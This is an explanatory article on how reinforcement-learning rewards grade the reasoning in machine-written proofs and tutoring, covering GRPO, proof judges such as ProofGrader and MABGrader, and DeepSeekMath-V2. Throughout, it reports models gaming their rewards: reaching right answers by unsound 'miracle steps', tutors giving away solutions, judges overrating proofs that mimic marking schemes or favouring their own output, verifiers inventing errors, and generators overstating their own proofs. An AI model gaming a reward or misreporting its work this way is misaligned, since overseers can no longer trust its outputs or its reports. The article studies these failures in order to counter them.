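# Rewarding the quality of reasoning in proof writing and tutoring

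## Why a correct final answer is not enough

Developers train language models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. In mathematics, the score is usually a final-answer reward, which depends only on whether the last line matches a known answer. A reasoning-quality reward scores how sound, complete or instructive the written reasoning is, regardless of the final answer. The choice between them matters most in proof writing and tutoring, where the reader or student needs the reasoning itself.

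Suppose a model is asked whether n² + n is even for every whole number n. It tries n = 1, 2 and 3, gets 2, 6 and 12, and answers yes. The answer is right, but three cases cannot establish a claim about all whole numbers. A valid argument is just as short. The sum n² + n is always even because it equals n(n + 1), and one of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even, so their product is even. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a "false positive", a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning. Another of its examples cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get the correct answer, 1/4.

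Suppose a student cannot solve 3x + 5 = 20. The tutor explains that subtracting 5 from both sides gives 3x = 15, and that dividing by 3 gives x = 5. The tutor then asks what x is, and the student types 5.

A final-answer reward scores all of these as successes, since "yes", "1/4" and "5" match the key. The score doesn't depend on whether the student could solve 4x + 3 = 19 tomorrow. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor model on such a score, rewarding it only for its simulated student's later success. The tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of dialogues.

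Many proof problems leave no final answer to match. If the question above read "prove that n² + n is even", it would already contain the answer. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) assembled 204 competition problems, of which 58 ask for a proof, including half of the 62 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They collected solutions to the other 146 from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with final-answer rewards. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but graduate students with competition experience accepted the reasoning behind just under half of those correct answers. On the IMO problems, the models gave 13 right answers, none of them reached by sound reasoning.

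Mahdavi and colleagues, cited in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), found even lower rates in a manual analysis of 455 IMO shortlist problems. When the final answer was right, the full solution was also correct in 12.5% of cases for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini and none for DeepSeek-R1. Those models are now old, but Ren, Zhai and colleagues studied newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026). They class between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers in science and mathematics as "solution hacking", in which the model finds the answer by search, guessing or recall when the problem calls for a derivation. In their comparison of benchmarks, the share rises with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% at Olympiad level.

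The researchers' category is somewhat wider than invalid reasoning. One task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, tests nearby odd numbers and multiplies candidates until the product fits. A number has only one prime factorization, so this check settles the question, and a reader who wanted only a justified answer could accept it. The percentages measure how often models bypass the skill being tested, not how often their proofs are invalid. They may also be too low by the researchers' own standard, because the automatic detector caught only 61% of the cases experts had flagged.

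### How a reward changes the model

Most of the recent work on both tasks uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the current model writes a group of attempts, 64 in the original experiments. Each attempt i receives a reward r_i, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

advantage of attempt i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

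In the basic version, every token of an attempt (a token is a word or piece of a word) carries the attempt's advantage, which makes the token more likely in future if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two restraints keep each update small. A clip removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its previous value in one update, and a penalty grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy. The older method, PPO, needs a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves much memory but also means that only differences within the group count. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is why developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per problem than other methods.

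Suppose four solutions to one problem all end in the right answer, and an expert grades them 7, 3, 3 and 0 out of 7. The mean grade is 3.25 and the standard deviation is about 2.49.

| Solution | Final-answer reward | Advantage | Expert grade | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1.51 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.10 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.10 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.31 |

Under the final-answer reward, every attempt's score equals the average, so training does not favour the complete solution over the worthless one. Under the expert's grades, the model moves towards A and away from D. When all scores are equal, the standard deviation is also zero, so software usually either adds a tiny number to the denominator, which leaves an advantage of zero, or discards the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

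A wrong answer in the group makes matters worse. Suppose a fifth attempt misses the answer, so that the final-answer rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The four right answers now get an advantage of 0.5 each and the wrong one gets −2. Solution D, which the expert graded 0, gets the same reinforcement as A. Mang and colleagues found that a model may not need to reason to produce attempts like D. When they made a small model trained with final-answer rewards reply without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which its written solutions had contained a "miracle step", a jump to the correct result with no derivation behind it. Memorization during earlier training is probably part of the explanation.

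The grades also have limits. GRPO makes them relative, like any other reward, so in a group graded 3, 0, 0 and 0, the flawed solution that got the 3 would earn an advantage of 1.73 because it is the best in the group. No team can pay experts to grade every attempt in a long training run, so a judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's text, grades them instead. This raises the separate question of how closely judges agree with expert graders.

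The best argument for final-answer rewards is that a fixed rule for checking answers is harder to fool than a learned reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on its reasoning problems with fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reward hacking with a learned reward, a model that scored helpfulness. The trained model could raise its score by exploiting the scorer's biases while its performance on complex reasoning fell. Developers therefore have to choose between a reliable check that is too narrow and a check of what they actually want that makes more mistakes. Proof problems often have no final answer to check, and success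 on problems that do have one carries over to proofs only in part. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs and often accept wrong proofs as valid.

### What gets a score, and how finely

Rewarding reasoning can mean two different things. In proof writing and tutoring, the graded text is the product itself. Elsewhere, developers grade hidden reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before its reply, as a means to better answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to put its reasoning and its answer in separately marked sections, but the reward placed no constraint on what the reasoning contained. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek treated this as a defect for users, but it did not stop the model from getting answers right. In a proof,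 the same defect would be unacceptable. A system can also produce both kinds of text and treat them differently. For example, the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained can plan its turns in hidden text that the student never sees.

Mang and colleagues propose a remedy that uses problems with known answers but grades the whole written solution against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that problem. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Better reasoning is used here to make answers more dependable, and the answer key is still available as a check, which a proof grader doesn't have.

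How finely a reward divides the text is separate from whether it judges the reasoning or the final answer. A step-level reward scores each step or turn, while other rewards give the whole text one score. The usual terms obscure this distinction. In the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, an "outcome reward model" is any model that scores a complete response, and a "process reward model" is any model that scores steps. But a score for a complete response can be based entirely on the reasoning. DeepSeekMath-V2 gives each proof 1, 0.5 or 0 according to the errors a judge finds in it, without using a final answer.

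Conversely, a step-level score can amount to a final-answer reward. Many step-scoring models learn to predict a step's "value", the chance that a solution continuing from there will end in the right answer. Developers estimate it by having a model finish the solution many times and counting how often the answer is right. According to the survey, a logically correct step need not raise that chance. An invalid one may raise it a great deal. For example, a miracle step that gives the correct result without justification should have a very high value. Other step-scoring models learn to judge whether each step is correct, and only these reward the quality of the reasoning.

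GRPO can use either one score for a whole response or a separate score for each step. In the step-level version, each step's score is normalized, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps. Most of the prominent systems for tutoring and for writing proofs in ordinary language still give one score to a whole dialogue or proof. The main exception is formal proofs, where a program can check each step.

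### A short history of step-level supervision

The preference for whole-text scores is fairly recent. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on answers, using school word problems. Both kinds led to similar rates of wrong answers. But among correctly answered problems, the best model trained on answers without human-written solutions made reasoning errors in 12.4%, against 3.8% for the best model trained on steps, though these estimates were noisy. Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released 800,000 labels that people had given to individual steps, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A model trained on these labels picked the best of many solutions by a version of GPT-4, and its pick had the right answer on 78.2% of a set of competition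 problems. That experiment shaped the field's expectations, but it measured success by final answers and did not use reinforcement learning to train the generator (the model that writes the solutions).

Later results qualified those expectations. *DeepSeekMath* still found step-level rewards somewhat better than whole-text ones in its GRPO runs, but noted that about 20% of the human step labels were wrong. The DeepSeek-R1 team tried step-scoring models early on and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons from the team's report: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned step reward invites reward hacking and needs repeated retraining. Reviewing the literature, Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that step scores often help to select among finished solutions, but that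 their advantage as a training signal is less clear. Researchers have recently put more effort into judges that write a critique or apply a rubric before scoring.

Step-level training is still in use. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO, with solutions about a third shorter, and also outperforms a separately trained step-scoring model. These results cover accuracy and length, so they don't establish whether the steps are sounder. A judge can also check each step but return a single score for the whole solution. The checker in *Right Is Not Enough*, by Guo and colleagues, examines each step given the ones before it and accepts a solution only if every step passes. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, this raised the F1 score for spotting flawed solutions, which reflects both missed flaws and false alarms, from 75.9% to 83.4%.

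### Where proofs and tutoring part ways

Whether a proof is valid does not depend on who reads it, so a judge needs only the problem and the proof. If two graders disagree about whether a step follows from the lines before it, one of them has made a mistake that the other can point out. Convention does affect how much detail a proof includes, since authors leave out more for experts than for beginners. The middle grade in DeepSeekMath-V2 covers sound proofs with small errors or omissions.

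Whether a tutor's turn is good depends on the student. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 3x + 5 = 20, the tutor asks what happens if you subtract 5 from both sides. That question may be all a student needs if they understand equations but are stuck. It does little for a student who doesn't see why the same operation is allowed on both sides, and it wastes a turn for one who had already reached 3x = 15 and then made a mistake in the division. To score the question, a judge therefore needs to know what the student already understood and, ideally, what the student can do afterwards.

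Tutoring research therefore puts a student into the training loop, usually a language model that plays the learner. This simulated student's replies vary from run to run, so the same tutor turn can come before a success in one dialogue and a failure in the next, and the tutor's reward varies with it. Proof grading does not have this uncertainty. Tutoring also needs a different standard of completeness, because a tutor often has to leave a gap on purpose for the student to fill, whereas a proof loses marks for each gap. A judge that applied a proof grader's criteria to tutoring would favour full explanations, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues instructed their judges to reject.

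## Grading written proofs: how closely models match experts

Researchers can test a proof judge before anyone trains on its scores by comparing its grades with experts' grades on the same proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built a test set for this purpose, ProofBench, and used it to design a judge, ProofGrader.

ProofBench contains 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 435. Experts with national Olympiad or Putnam-level experience graded each proof from 0 to 7.

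The experts worked from marking schemes, each a rubric for a single problem that sets out how many points each step earns and which flaws lose points. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from official or other trusted solutions. One 2025 USAMO problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Reducing the problem to a simpler case earns 1 point, and each of the three main steps earns 2. A proof that stops after the first main step can earn at most 3 points, and one that only works through examples earns none. The experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality. They used the schemes as guides, so a valid proof with an unexpected approach could still earn full marks.

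Experts do not always agree with each other either. Two of them independently graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. They discussed larger differences until they agreed on a grade. The experts could also consult a model's assessment of the proof, which may have moved some of their grades closer to those that models tend to give.

### What the judge reads

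Ma and colleagues tried six models as judges. Each one graded the proofs under four conditions: with only a reference solution, only the marking scheme, both, or neither. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in points between the judge's grade and the experts' grade.

| Judge | Both | Marking scheme only | Reference solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
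| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

The marking scheme accounts for most of the improvement. A reference solution alone helps less, and it hardly helps DeepSeek-R1. For every judge except o3, adding the reference solution to the marking scheme makes grading slightly worse.

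Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model mattered most, then the material it received, then the wording of its instructions. The wording did matter least, with o3's error ranging from 0.96 when the instructions allowed alternative proofs to 1.10 when they required following the marking scheme strictly. But model choice ranks first largely because of GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering. With the marking scheme alone, the errors of the other five judges are within 0.28 points of one another. Removing the scheme and giving them no other material raises each one's error by at least 0.61 points. A developer choosing among reasoning models therefore has more to gain from a good marking scheme than from picking the best of those models.

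Without either document, o3 scored weak proofs (0 to 2 points) 1.7 points higher on average than it did with both, and strong proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points lower. It gave one Putnam proof 7 points, calling it "essentially correct". With both documents, it found that an inequality the proof relied on fails for some values, and gave the proof 1 point. These shifts were largest on problems o3 could not solve itself.

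Part of the agreement also comes from the judge and the experts using the same marking scheme. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a fresh scheme from the same instructions, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. That increase cancels about half of the improvement from adding the original scheme to the reference solution. A team that trains on new problems will usually have only fresh schemes, so it should expect an error closer to 1.16.

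ProofGrader is o3 with both documents and the flexible instructions. It grades each proof five times and takes the median, which lowers the mean absolute error from an average of 0.981 for a single run to 0.926. A two-pass procedure, in which o3 first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then graded it, raised the error to 1.07, though the same procedure helped the weaker o4-mini.

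ProofGrader's average error of 0.926 points includes some much larger errors. Its grade is within one point of the experts' on 77.7% of proofs and off by two or more on the rest, too high about as often as too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs on which its runs went badly wrong. ProofGrader gave too much credit to proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme or used an impressive technique, even when the central claim was false. It also treated fatal gaps as missing details. It gave too little credit to proofs that began with a failed approach and then restarted with a valid one, because human graders had marked only the final argument.

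Model judges also show some bias towards their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, and DeepSeek-R1 graded its own 0.99 too high. The o3 judge graded its own proofs slightly too low, but it made its largest errors on them.

### Picking the best of sixteen

A judge used with GRPO has to rank attempts at the same problem correctly, as well as come close to expert grades on average. Best-of-n selection tests this ranking. A model writes n proofs of one statement, the judge scores them, and the experimenters look up the expert grade of the top-scoring proof. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts graded all 464.

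At n = 16, the proofs that ProofGrader selected had an average expert grade of 4.14 out of 7. A simple judge that only called proofs correct or incorrect reached 2.48. Always taking the proof with the highest expert grade gives 4.62, which is the most any selection method could achieve with these proofs. ProofGrader therefore closes 78% of the gap:

(4.14 − 2.48) ÷ (4.62 − 2.48) = 1.66 ÷ 2.14 ≈ 0.78

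A binary grade does badly here because it doesn't rank proofs that fall on the same side of the cutoff. If experts would grade four attempts 6, 3, 1 and 0, none is complete, so a strict binary judge rejects all four and has to pick one at random, for an average expert grade of 2.5. A judge with a finer scale can pick the 6 even if each of its grades is a point off. Under GRPO, four equal rejections would also give the model no training signal. Groups like this are common on hard problems. Even the strongest models earned 6 or more points on fewer than 30% of the problems in ProofBench. A lenient binary judge that accepts both a 5 and a 7 also cannot rank them.

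Running a binary judge repeatedly can recover some of the ranking that a single verdict loses. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-RM*, ran a binary judge eight times on each proof and averaged the verdicts, so a proof that passed six times ranked above one that passed twice. However, that average measures how often the judge accepts a proof, not how far the proof gets toward a solution. ProofGrader combines a finer scale with a marking scheme and five runs, so the scale may not explain its whole advantage.

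ProofGrader also selected better proofs than two methods in which o3 compared attempts in pairs. One compared all 120 pairs among the 16 attempts, and the other ran a knockout tournament. This is useful for training because GRPO needs a separate score for each attempt, which ProofGrader provides.

### Proofs with planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built Trojan-Bench, a set of 48 solutions, by planting errors in correct proofs, whereas the mistakes in ProofBench were made by three models. They started from the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, picked a target grade at random for each new solution, and planted errors that should bring it down to that grade under the marking scheme. The most frequent errors are logical gaps (27) and misapplied theorems (18), followed by conceptual errors, calculation slips and incomplete justifications.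 Much of the text around the errors still comes from a correct proof, so a judge cannot rely on a generally poor impression.

The main measure in this study is quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two graders' grades) ÷ (average squared difference if one paired their grades at random)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Squaring the differences makes one four-point error count as much as sixteen one-point errors. Suppose experts grade four proofs 0, 0, 7 and 7. A judge that gives 0, 1, 6 and 7 has an average squared difference of 0.5, against 21.5 if its grades were paired with the experts' at random, so its kappa is 0.98. A judge that gives every proof a 7 gets half the grades right, but its kappa is 0 because random pairing would do just as well.

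The mean absolute error has no such correction, so it can make a judge look more accurate than it is when most proofs are bad. Ma and colleagues also ran ProofGrader on proofs by two small models, and its error fell to 0.43. About 70% of those proofs had earned 0 points. A judge that gave them all a 0 would have had an error of 0.85, lower than ProofGrader's main reported error of 0.926 on the harder set.

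On Trojan-Bench, two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of solutions and were within one point on 85%. Ospanov and colleagues evaluated 20 models as judges. With the reference solution and marking scheme, the highest kappa was 0.69, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its grades averaged over 16 attempts. Without those documents, the highest was 0.53, from GPT-5-mini. With only 48 solutions to six problems, some of the difference between 0.69 and 0.76 could be chance. The newest model family tested, DeepSeek-V4, dates from April 2026, and later models may do better. Still, planted errors are harder to grade. With both documents, GPT-5 was off by about 1.1 points on ProofBench. On Trojan-Bench, it was off by about 1.6 in a single attempt with both documents, mostly because it graded too generously.

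Some weaker judges agreed better with the experts when they had no marking scheme. One solution to the sixth problem starts by defining a graph with the wrong objects, so the theorem it uses later does not apply. The experts gave it 0. Without a scheme, GPT-5-mini gave it 0.75 points on average and identified the first step as the fatal flaw. With the scheme, it noted the same flaw but still credited the later steps that depended on it, for an average of 5.62. Adding the scheme also raised Kimi K2.5's score from 0.69 points to a perfect 7 on a solution to the same problem that the experts had also graded 0. Because a marking scheme describes a correct proof, a wrong proof that names the same theorems in the same order appears to satisfy it line by line.

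Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to the limits of smaller models and report that stronger ones account for an early error when grading later steps. Their own examples suggest that stronger models still sometimes fail to do so. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 5.25 points to a solution of the sixth problem that deserved 0, again because it credited steps built on a false definition. In another solution, it treated an algebraic error that broke an induction as a typo and awarded 7 points in all 16 attempts, whereas the human grade was 5.

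Voting cannot fix errors like these. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed with one another on 38 of the 48 solutions, and a majority vote was no more accurate than one attempt. Ospanov and colleagues therefore designed MABGrader, which makes the model argue for grades it would not have chosen. The name refers to the multi-armed bandit, the problem of dividing a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs. The model first writes eight defences of the solution's grade, one for each grade from 0 to 7. It then acts as a referee and rates how fair a defence is, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion. After rating each defence once, it picks the next one to rate by the highest value of

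average rating so far + c × √(2 ln t ÷ number of times rated)

where t counts the rounds and c sets how much the method favours defences it has rarely examined. The study used 16 ratings in total.

MABGrader raised kappa for Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.63. The reported 26.4% gain over ProofGrader is the average of four models' relative gains: 0%, 30%, 37% and 39%. The baseline used ProofGrader's instructions with a majority vote by the same model, not the original o3 judge.

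Some of the improvement may come from stricter grading, because MABGrader chooses the lower grade when two defences tie. In the example of the algebraic error, the referee gave full marks to the defences of both 5 and 7, and the tie-break alone produced the correct 5. This rule helps on a set where judges are usually too generous, but it can overcorrect. Qwen3.5-27B went from grading almost two points too high to almost one point too low. MABGrader also works only on problems that have a reference solution and a marking scheme.

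### Other yardsticks, and cheaper labels

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of Olympiad-level proof problems with grading guidelines that measures how well models write proofs, and IMO-GradingBench, which measures how well they grade them. The same team built an automatic grader that reads a reference solution and the guidelines. Ospanov and colleagues tested its instructions on Trojan-Bench with four models, using 16 votes per solution, and found kappas between 0.26 and 0.55. ProofGrader's instructions did slightly better with each model.

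The Open Proof Corpus, by Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), is larger but coarser, with about 5,000 proofs that people labelled as correct or incorrect. On its test set, o3 gave the right verdict for 83.1% of proofs and DeepSeek-R1 for 80.9%, according to figures that Yang and colleagues reproduce. Human graders agree with each other on about 90.4% of such verdicts, a figure that Ospanov and colleagues take from Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues. Because the labels are binary, the corpus is a good test of whether a judge can recognize a valid proof, but not of whether it can give sensible partial credit.

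Labels like these are expensive. Yang and colleagues cite the same authors' estimate that a single Olympiad question takes several hours and hundreds of dollars of expert time. Their own project, Proof-RM, trains a judge on labels mostly from other models, with people checking samples.

The method starts from problems with known proofs, taken from competitions, exams and real student scripts. Four models then produce new proofs by rewording an existing one, writing one from scratch, or filling in key steps that the researchers have removed from a good proof. The last technique is particularly useful because the errors it produces tend to be subtle and surrounded by sound reasoning, much like the planted errors in Trojan-Bench.

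Next, three models check each proof, five times in total, and the researchers keep it only if all five verdicts agree. They group the proofs by source, technique and generating model, and people check samples from each group in three rounds. The researchers discard an entire group if agreement between human and model verdicts falls below a threshold, which rises from 75% in the first round to 90% in the last. By the last round, people have checked about 2.5% of the proofs. This process produced 20,904 labelled examples in about 100 hours, and the researchers estimate that it saved over 90% of the time needed to check every proof.

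The new judge learns by reinforcement learning. It reads a proof, reasons about it and gives a verdict, and its reward depends on whether the verdict matches the label. Careless checking can still lead to the right verdict, so this reward has the same weakness as the final-answer rewards that proof judges are meant to improve on. Yang and colleagues found that long training runs collapsed into repetitive and incoherent text. They added another model that checked the judge's reasoning for repetition, irrelevant text and hasty conclusions, and withheld the reward when it found them. This model did not check the mathematics, so it could stop the collapse without ensuring that the judge found the real error.

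The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, gave the right verdict on 82.4% of the team's test proofs, up from 72.5% before training. Two of the models that had supplied its labels, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 75%. The trained model probably scored higher than these two because five unanimous verdicts are more reliable than one. On the Open Proof Corpus, it scored 81.3%, slightly below the published figures for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This comparison is approximate because the team removed problems that overlapped with its training data, while the published figures cover the original test set.

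Requiring unanimous labels also excludes proofs on which the labelling models disagree, and these are often the hardest to judge. A mistake that all three models make still enters the training data, unless it is common enough in one group for the human sample to reveal it.

### When the proofs change

Every agreement figure describes a judge on a particular collection of proofs. When Ospanov and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a reference solution and a marking scheme, its kappa was 0.80 on ProofBench but 0.36 on solutions with planted errors. The two values are not strictly comparable, because kappa also depends on how widely the grades are spread, but a developer who had seen only the first would have badly overestimated the judge.

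Early in reinforcement learning, a weak generator writes mostly worthless proofs, which are easy to grade. As it improves, more of its proofs are nearly right, and the judge has to find a single broken step in a long, plausible argument. ProofGrader's error was about twice as large on proofs by strong models as on those by weak ones, so the judge's grades may become less reliable as the generator improves.

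Training also rewards proofs that the judge overrates. If four attempts all deserve 3 points but the judge gives one of them 6, GRPO makes that attempt more likely and the other three less likely. Random mistakes favour different kinds of proof each time, so their effect largely cancels over many updates. But if the judge is responding to a feature of the text, such as headings that match the marking scheme, it keeps overrating proofs with that feature, and the generator learns to produce it. The proofs that ProofGrader overrated had features of this kind.

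Best-of-n selection applies a mild version of the same pressure, because a larger n gives the judge more chances to pick a proof it overrates. ProofGrader's selections kept improving up to n = 16, while some pairwise comparison methods got worse as n grew. That is encouraging, but all 16 attempts came from o3, which had never been trained with this judge's rewards. Ma and colleagues have not yet used ProofGrader to train a generator, so its error of 0.926 applies only to proofs by models that had no chance to learn what it overlooks.

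## DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding a proof and an honest assessment of it

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a judge's scores to train the model that writes proofs. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in November 2025 as an open download with 685 billion parameters, as Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (2025). Shao and colleagues began with a verifier, a judge that looks for errors in a proof and scores it. They then trained a meta-verifier to check whether the errors the verifier reports are real. Once they had both, they trained a generator to write proofs and assess its own work accurately.

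The verifier has a harder task than ProofGrader because it applies one general rubric to every problem, without a reference solution or marking scheme. Ma and colleagues found that o3 graded much less accurately without those documents. Shao and colleagues expected training to make up for their absence, since people can find errors in a proof without a reference solution. Such a verifier could also judge proofs of open problems, which have no known solution.

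### Training the verifier

The team collected 17,503 problems from the contest archive of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. It favoured olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the candidate proofs. That model tended to write short proofs with many errors, so the team had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample from different fields:

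- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

A proof that relies on a result from a published paper also has to prove that result, or it cannot score 1.

The verifier learned by GRPO to write an analysis of each proof, listing any errors it found and ending with a score. Its reward depended on how close this score came to the expert's:

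R_score = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

If the expert gave a proof 0, a prediction of 0 gets a reward of 1, a prediction of 0.5 gets 0.5, and a prediction of 1 gets 0. The team multiplied this reward by R_format, which is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Under this rule, a verifier gains nothing by predicting a middle score when it is unsure. Suppose experts give a score of 1 to 70% of the proofs of some type and 0 to the other 30%. A verifier that always predicts 1 for these proofs gets an average reward of 0.7, while one that always predicts 0.5 gets 0.5.

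The weakness is that the reward does not depend on which errors the verifier lists. Suppose a proof makes a fatal error by dividing both sides of an equation by x − y without ruling out that x equals y. The expert gives it 0. The verifier misses this error, wrongly lists the case n = 1 as missing, and also gives the proof 0. It earns the full reward even though its analysis is entirely wrong. The reward that Yang and colleagues used for Proof-RM had the same weakness.

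An invented error is harmful when a generator uses the analysis to revise its proof, because the generator will try to fix a correct step. Other judges also invent errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes three baseline systems that rejected valid research-level proofs over gaps that did not exist, and repeatedly accepted some invalid ones.

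### Checking the reported errors

Shao and colleagues also had experts score the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained the meta-verifier to predict these scores. An analysis gets 0 if all the errors it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If every reported error is real, or the analysis reports none, it gets 1, but this drops to 0.5 if the analysis misstates something or the score it gives the proof does not fit the errors it found.

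The team then added the meta-verifier's score, R_meta, to the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the parts are multiplied, a correct score cannot make up for invented errors. The table shows how this affects the proof with the faulty division, assuming a correct layout.

| Verifier's analysis | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
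| Finds the faulty division | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds it and invents another error | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only invents an error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports no errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row has a meta-verification score of 1 because the meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious ones. Meta-verification therefore penalizes only false alarms, which makes it easier because the meta-verifier can check the reported errors without searching the whole proof. Missed errors reduce the verifier's reward only through R_score, which needs a trustworthy score for the proof.

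On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Training had rewarded the verifier for raising these ratings, so experts might have seen a smaller improvement. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the verifier learned to justify its scores better without getting better at telling good proofs from bad ones.

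The team trained this improved verifier on both sets of expert scores, so one model could check both proofs and analyses. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) later used a similar reward but scored each analysis by its agreement with experts' findings. Such a reward could also penalize a verifier for missing an error that the experts had found, but it needs expert material for every training proof.

### The generator's reward

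The simplest way to train the generator would be to reward it with the verifier's score for each proof. But when Shao and colleagues asked a generator trained this way to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws, although it could use criticism from outside.

They therefore made the assessment part of the task. The generator writes a proof, Y, followed by a self-analysis, Z, in the same form as a verifier's analysis and with a score of its own. Its instructions contain the grading rubric and a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" The reward for the whole response is

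R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = R_score × R_meta

The parts have these meanings:

- R_format is 1 if the response contains a proof and a self-analysis in the required form, and otherwise 0.
- R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof: 0, 0.5 or 1.
- R_score is 1 minus the distance between the generator's score for its own proof and the verifier's score for it.
- R_meta is the meta-verification score of the self-analysis, which shows whether the errors it reports are real.

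The next table works through five responses, assuming that R_format and R_meta are both 1.

| Proof, by the verifier's score | Generator's own score | 0.76 × R_Y | 0.24 × R_Z | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Half-right (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Half-right (0.5) | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Wrong (0) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Wrong (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

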